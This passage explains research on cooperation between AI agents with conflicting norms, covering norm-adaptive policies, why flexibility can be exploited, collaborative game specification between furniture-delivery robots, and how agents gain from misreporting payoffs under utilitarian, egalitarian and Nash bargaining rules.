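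The LOLA results are less informative in this game because LOLA nearly always produced fairly equal outcomes. The researchers therefore labelled the runs slightly closer to the highest total reward "utilitarian", and agents from runs with different labels clashed little more than agents from runs with the same label.

### Agents that can change norms

Stastny and colleagues define a norm as a set of acceptable policies, a test for violations, and a punishment. An agent that sticks to one norm can do little about a disagreement. In the concert game it keeps going to its own concert, and in the coin game it may start a feud. A norm-adaptive policy can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far.

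Their version works like this:

1. The designer gives the agent a set of acceptable welfare functions, and the agent starts with one of them.
2. If the partner's behaviour fits another function in the set, the agent draws a function from the set again.
3. If the behaviour fits none of them, the agent treats it as cheating and punishes it.

Suppose two agents both accept Bach and Stravinsky, notice a mismatch at once, and choose again between the two with equal probability. They have a one-half chance of matching each round, so on average they lose only one round before they match. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no norm in common.

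In the coin game, the pair of an inequity-averse agent and a utilitarian one scored 0.12. The score rises to 0.69 if only the inequity-averse agent becomes flexible and to 0.91 if only the utilitarian one does. However, the score does not show which agent gave something up for the improvement, because it rates each pair by whichever norm gives that pair the highest score.

### Why flexibility can be exploited

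An agent that accepts both norms will follow its partner's norm if the partner accepts only one. In the draft, Stastny and colleagues study this with a protocol for the concert game. Before playing, each agent announces which norms it accepts. If the lists overlap, the program picks one of the shared norms at random. If they don't, each agent follows its own favourite.

| | Player 2 accepts only inequity-averse | Player 2 accepts both |
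|---|---|---|
| Player 1 accepts only utilitarian | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 accepts both | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both players accept both norms, they never end up with nothing. But this is not an equilibrium, because player 1 can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by announcing only the utilitarian norm, and player 2 can raise its payoff from 1.5 to 2 by announcing only the other norm. If both do this, each gets 0.

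In the equilibrium where both players choose at random, each insists on its favourite one third of the time. They fail to agree in one case in nine, and their average payoffs are 2.67 and 1.33. Each would do better if both were always flexible.

In a common-interest game, an agent never does worse by being flexible. If two cars announce which sides of the road they accept, "either" is at least as good as "left only", whatever the other car announces. This may not hold when agents have separate payoffs, so a protocol that solves the problem for a team with a shared reward can still leave such agents each refusing to give way.

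Stastny and colleagues argue that no design can remove the conflict completely. Suppose it is an equilibrium for both agents to follow the utilitarian norm, and player 2 earns 1 there. If player 2 could earn more by insisting on Stravinsky against the same partner, it would switch, and the pair of policies would not be an equilibrium. So a player 1 that cannot be exploited in this way must keep a stubborn player 2 from earning more than 1. By the same argument, an unexploitable player 2 must keep a stubborn player 1 from earning more than 2.

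(The paper states this limit for every pair of conflicting norms, but the argument supports it only when each agent insists on the norm it prefers. Two agents that each favour the other can do better.)

The limit still leaves room for improvement, since payoffs of 2 and 1 are better than 0 and 0. Agents that punish every deviation forever can do much worse than the limit. If their norms conflict, each eventually sees the other break its norm, and they punish each other for the rest of the game.

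### Agreeing on the game first

All these agents knew each other's payoffs. LOLA needed this information during training, and the tit-for-tat agents needed it during both training and play. Stastny and colleagues concede that real designers may not have identical simulators, and that some disagreements are about beliefs rather than welfare functions.

Jesse Clifton, a co-author of both papers, distinguishes two problems. In the equilibrium selection problem, agents agree on the game but choose different equilibria, as in the concert game. In the prior selection problem, they start with different beliefs about the game. A shared welfare function doesn't solve the second problem, because two agents that maximise the same function in different models of the game may still choose different actions.

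Clifton's proposed remedy is collaborative game specification:

1. Each agent has its own private model of the situation, including the payoffs.
2. Each reports a model to the other.
3. If the reports are close enough, the agents combine them into one game and follow the solution that an agreed rule selects.
4. If they are too far apart, each agent acts on its private model.

The sofa robots show how this can help. Both firms' simulators give 42 seconds for the front stairs, but one gives 40 for the back stairs and the other gives 45. The average for the back stairs is 42.5, so both robots take the front stairs. If the back stairs really take 40 seconds, the robots lose two seconds, far less than they would lose by pulling towards different staircases. Since both firms want only a quick delivery, neither has a reason to lie about its figures.

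The firms need to disclose only the quantities that affect the choice, a rule for combining them and a rule for choosing among solutions, rather than their whole simulators. The draft similarly argues that full agreement between designers will probably become impractical as systems grow more complex, and calls for methods that achieve most of the benefit with little communication.

### Who gains from a false report

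In a bargaining problem, players have to report how much each outcome is worth to them, and nobody else can easily check their reports. Suppose the players in the concert game have agreed on a welfare function and player 1 reports honestly.

Under the utilitarian function, honest reports lead both players to Bach, where their payoffs sum to 5, compared with 4 at Stravinsky. If player 2 instead reports ten times its true payoffs, 10 for Bach and 20 for Stravinsky, the sums become 14 and 22, and both go to Stravinsky. Player 2's true payoff rises from 1 to 2, while player 1's falls from 4 to 2.

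Under the egalitarian function, honest reports lead to Stravinsky, and player 1 is the one who gains by lying. If it divides its payoffs by ten, it reports 0.4 for Bach and 0.2 for Stravinsky. These are now the smaller of the two players' reported payoffs for each concert, so both players go to Bach, and player 1 earns 4 instead of 2.

The Nash function is immune to this trick because multiplying one player's payoffs by a constant does not change which outcome has the largest product. A subtler lie still works. If the players choose Bach with probability $p$, the product of their honest payoffs is

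$$(2 + 2p)(2 - p)$$

which is largest at $p = 1/2$. Suppose player 2 claims that Bach is worth nothing to it. The product becomes $(2 + 2p)(2 - 2p)$, which is largest at $p = 0$. The players then always go to Stravinsky, and player 2 earns 2 instead of 1.5. Player 1 can get Bach every time by claiming that Stravinsky is worth nothing to it. If both lie in this way, the product is $4p(2 - 2p)$ and they are back to tossing a coin.

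A player can also lie about what it would get without an agreement. If player 1 claims it could earn 2 on its own, its gain from an agreement appears to be only $2p$. The product is then $2p(2 - p)$, which again leads to Bach every time.

Requiring reports to be close enough limits such lies only where both agents have independent information. Either furniture firm can time a staircase itself and reject an implausible figure. Checking what a scratch on the wall costs the other firm is much harder, and a firm that pays for scratches has a reason to exaggerate their cost to get the sofa carried up the staircase it prefers.

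Institutions could change these incentives. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on games such as the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. Interventions drawn from game theory improved socially beneficial outcomes by up to 31%. For the furniture firms, one such intervention would be a contract that fines a firm for false figures, provided someone can inspect the figures afterwards.
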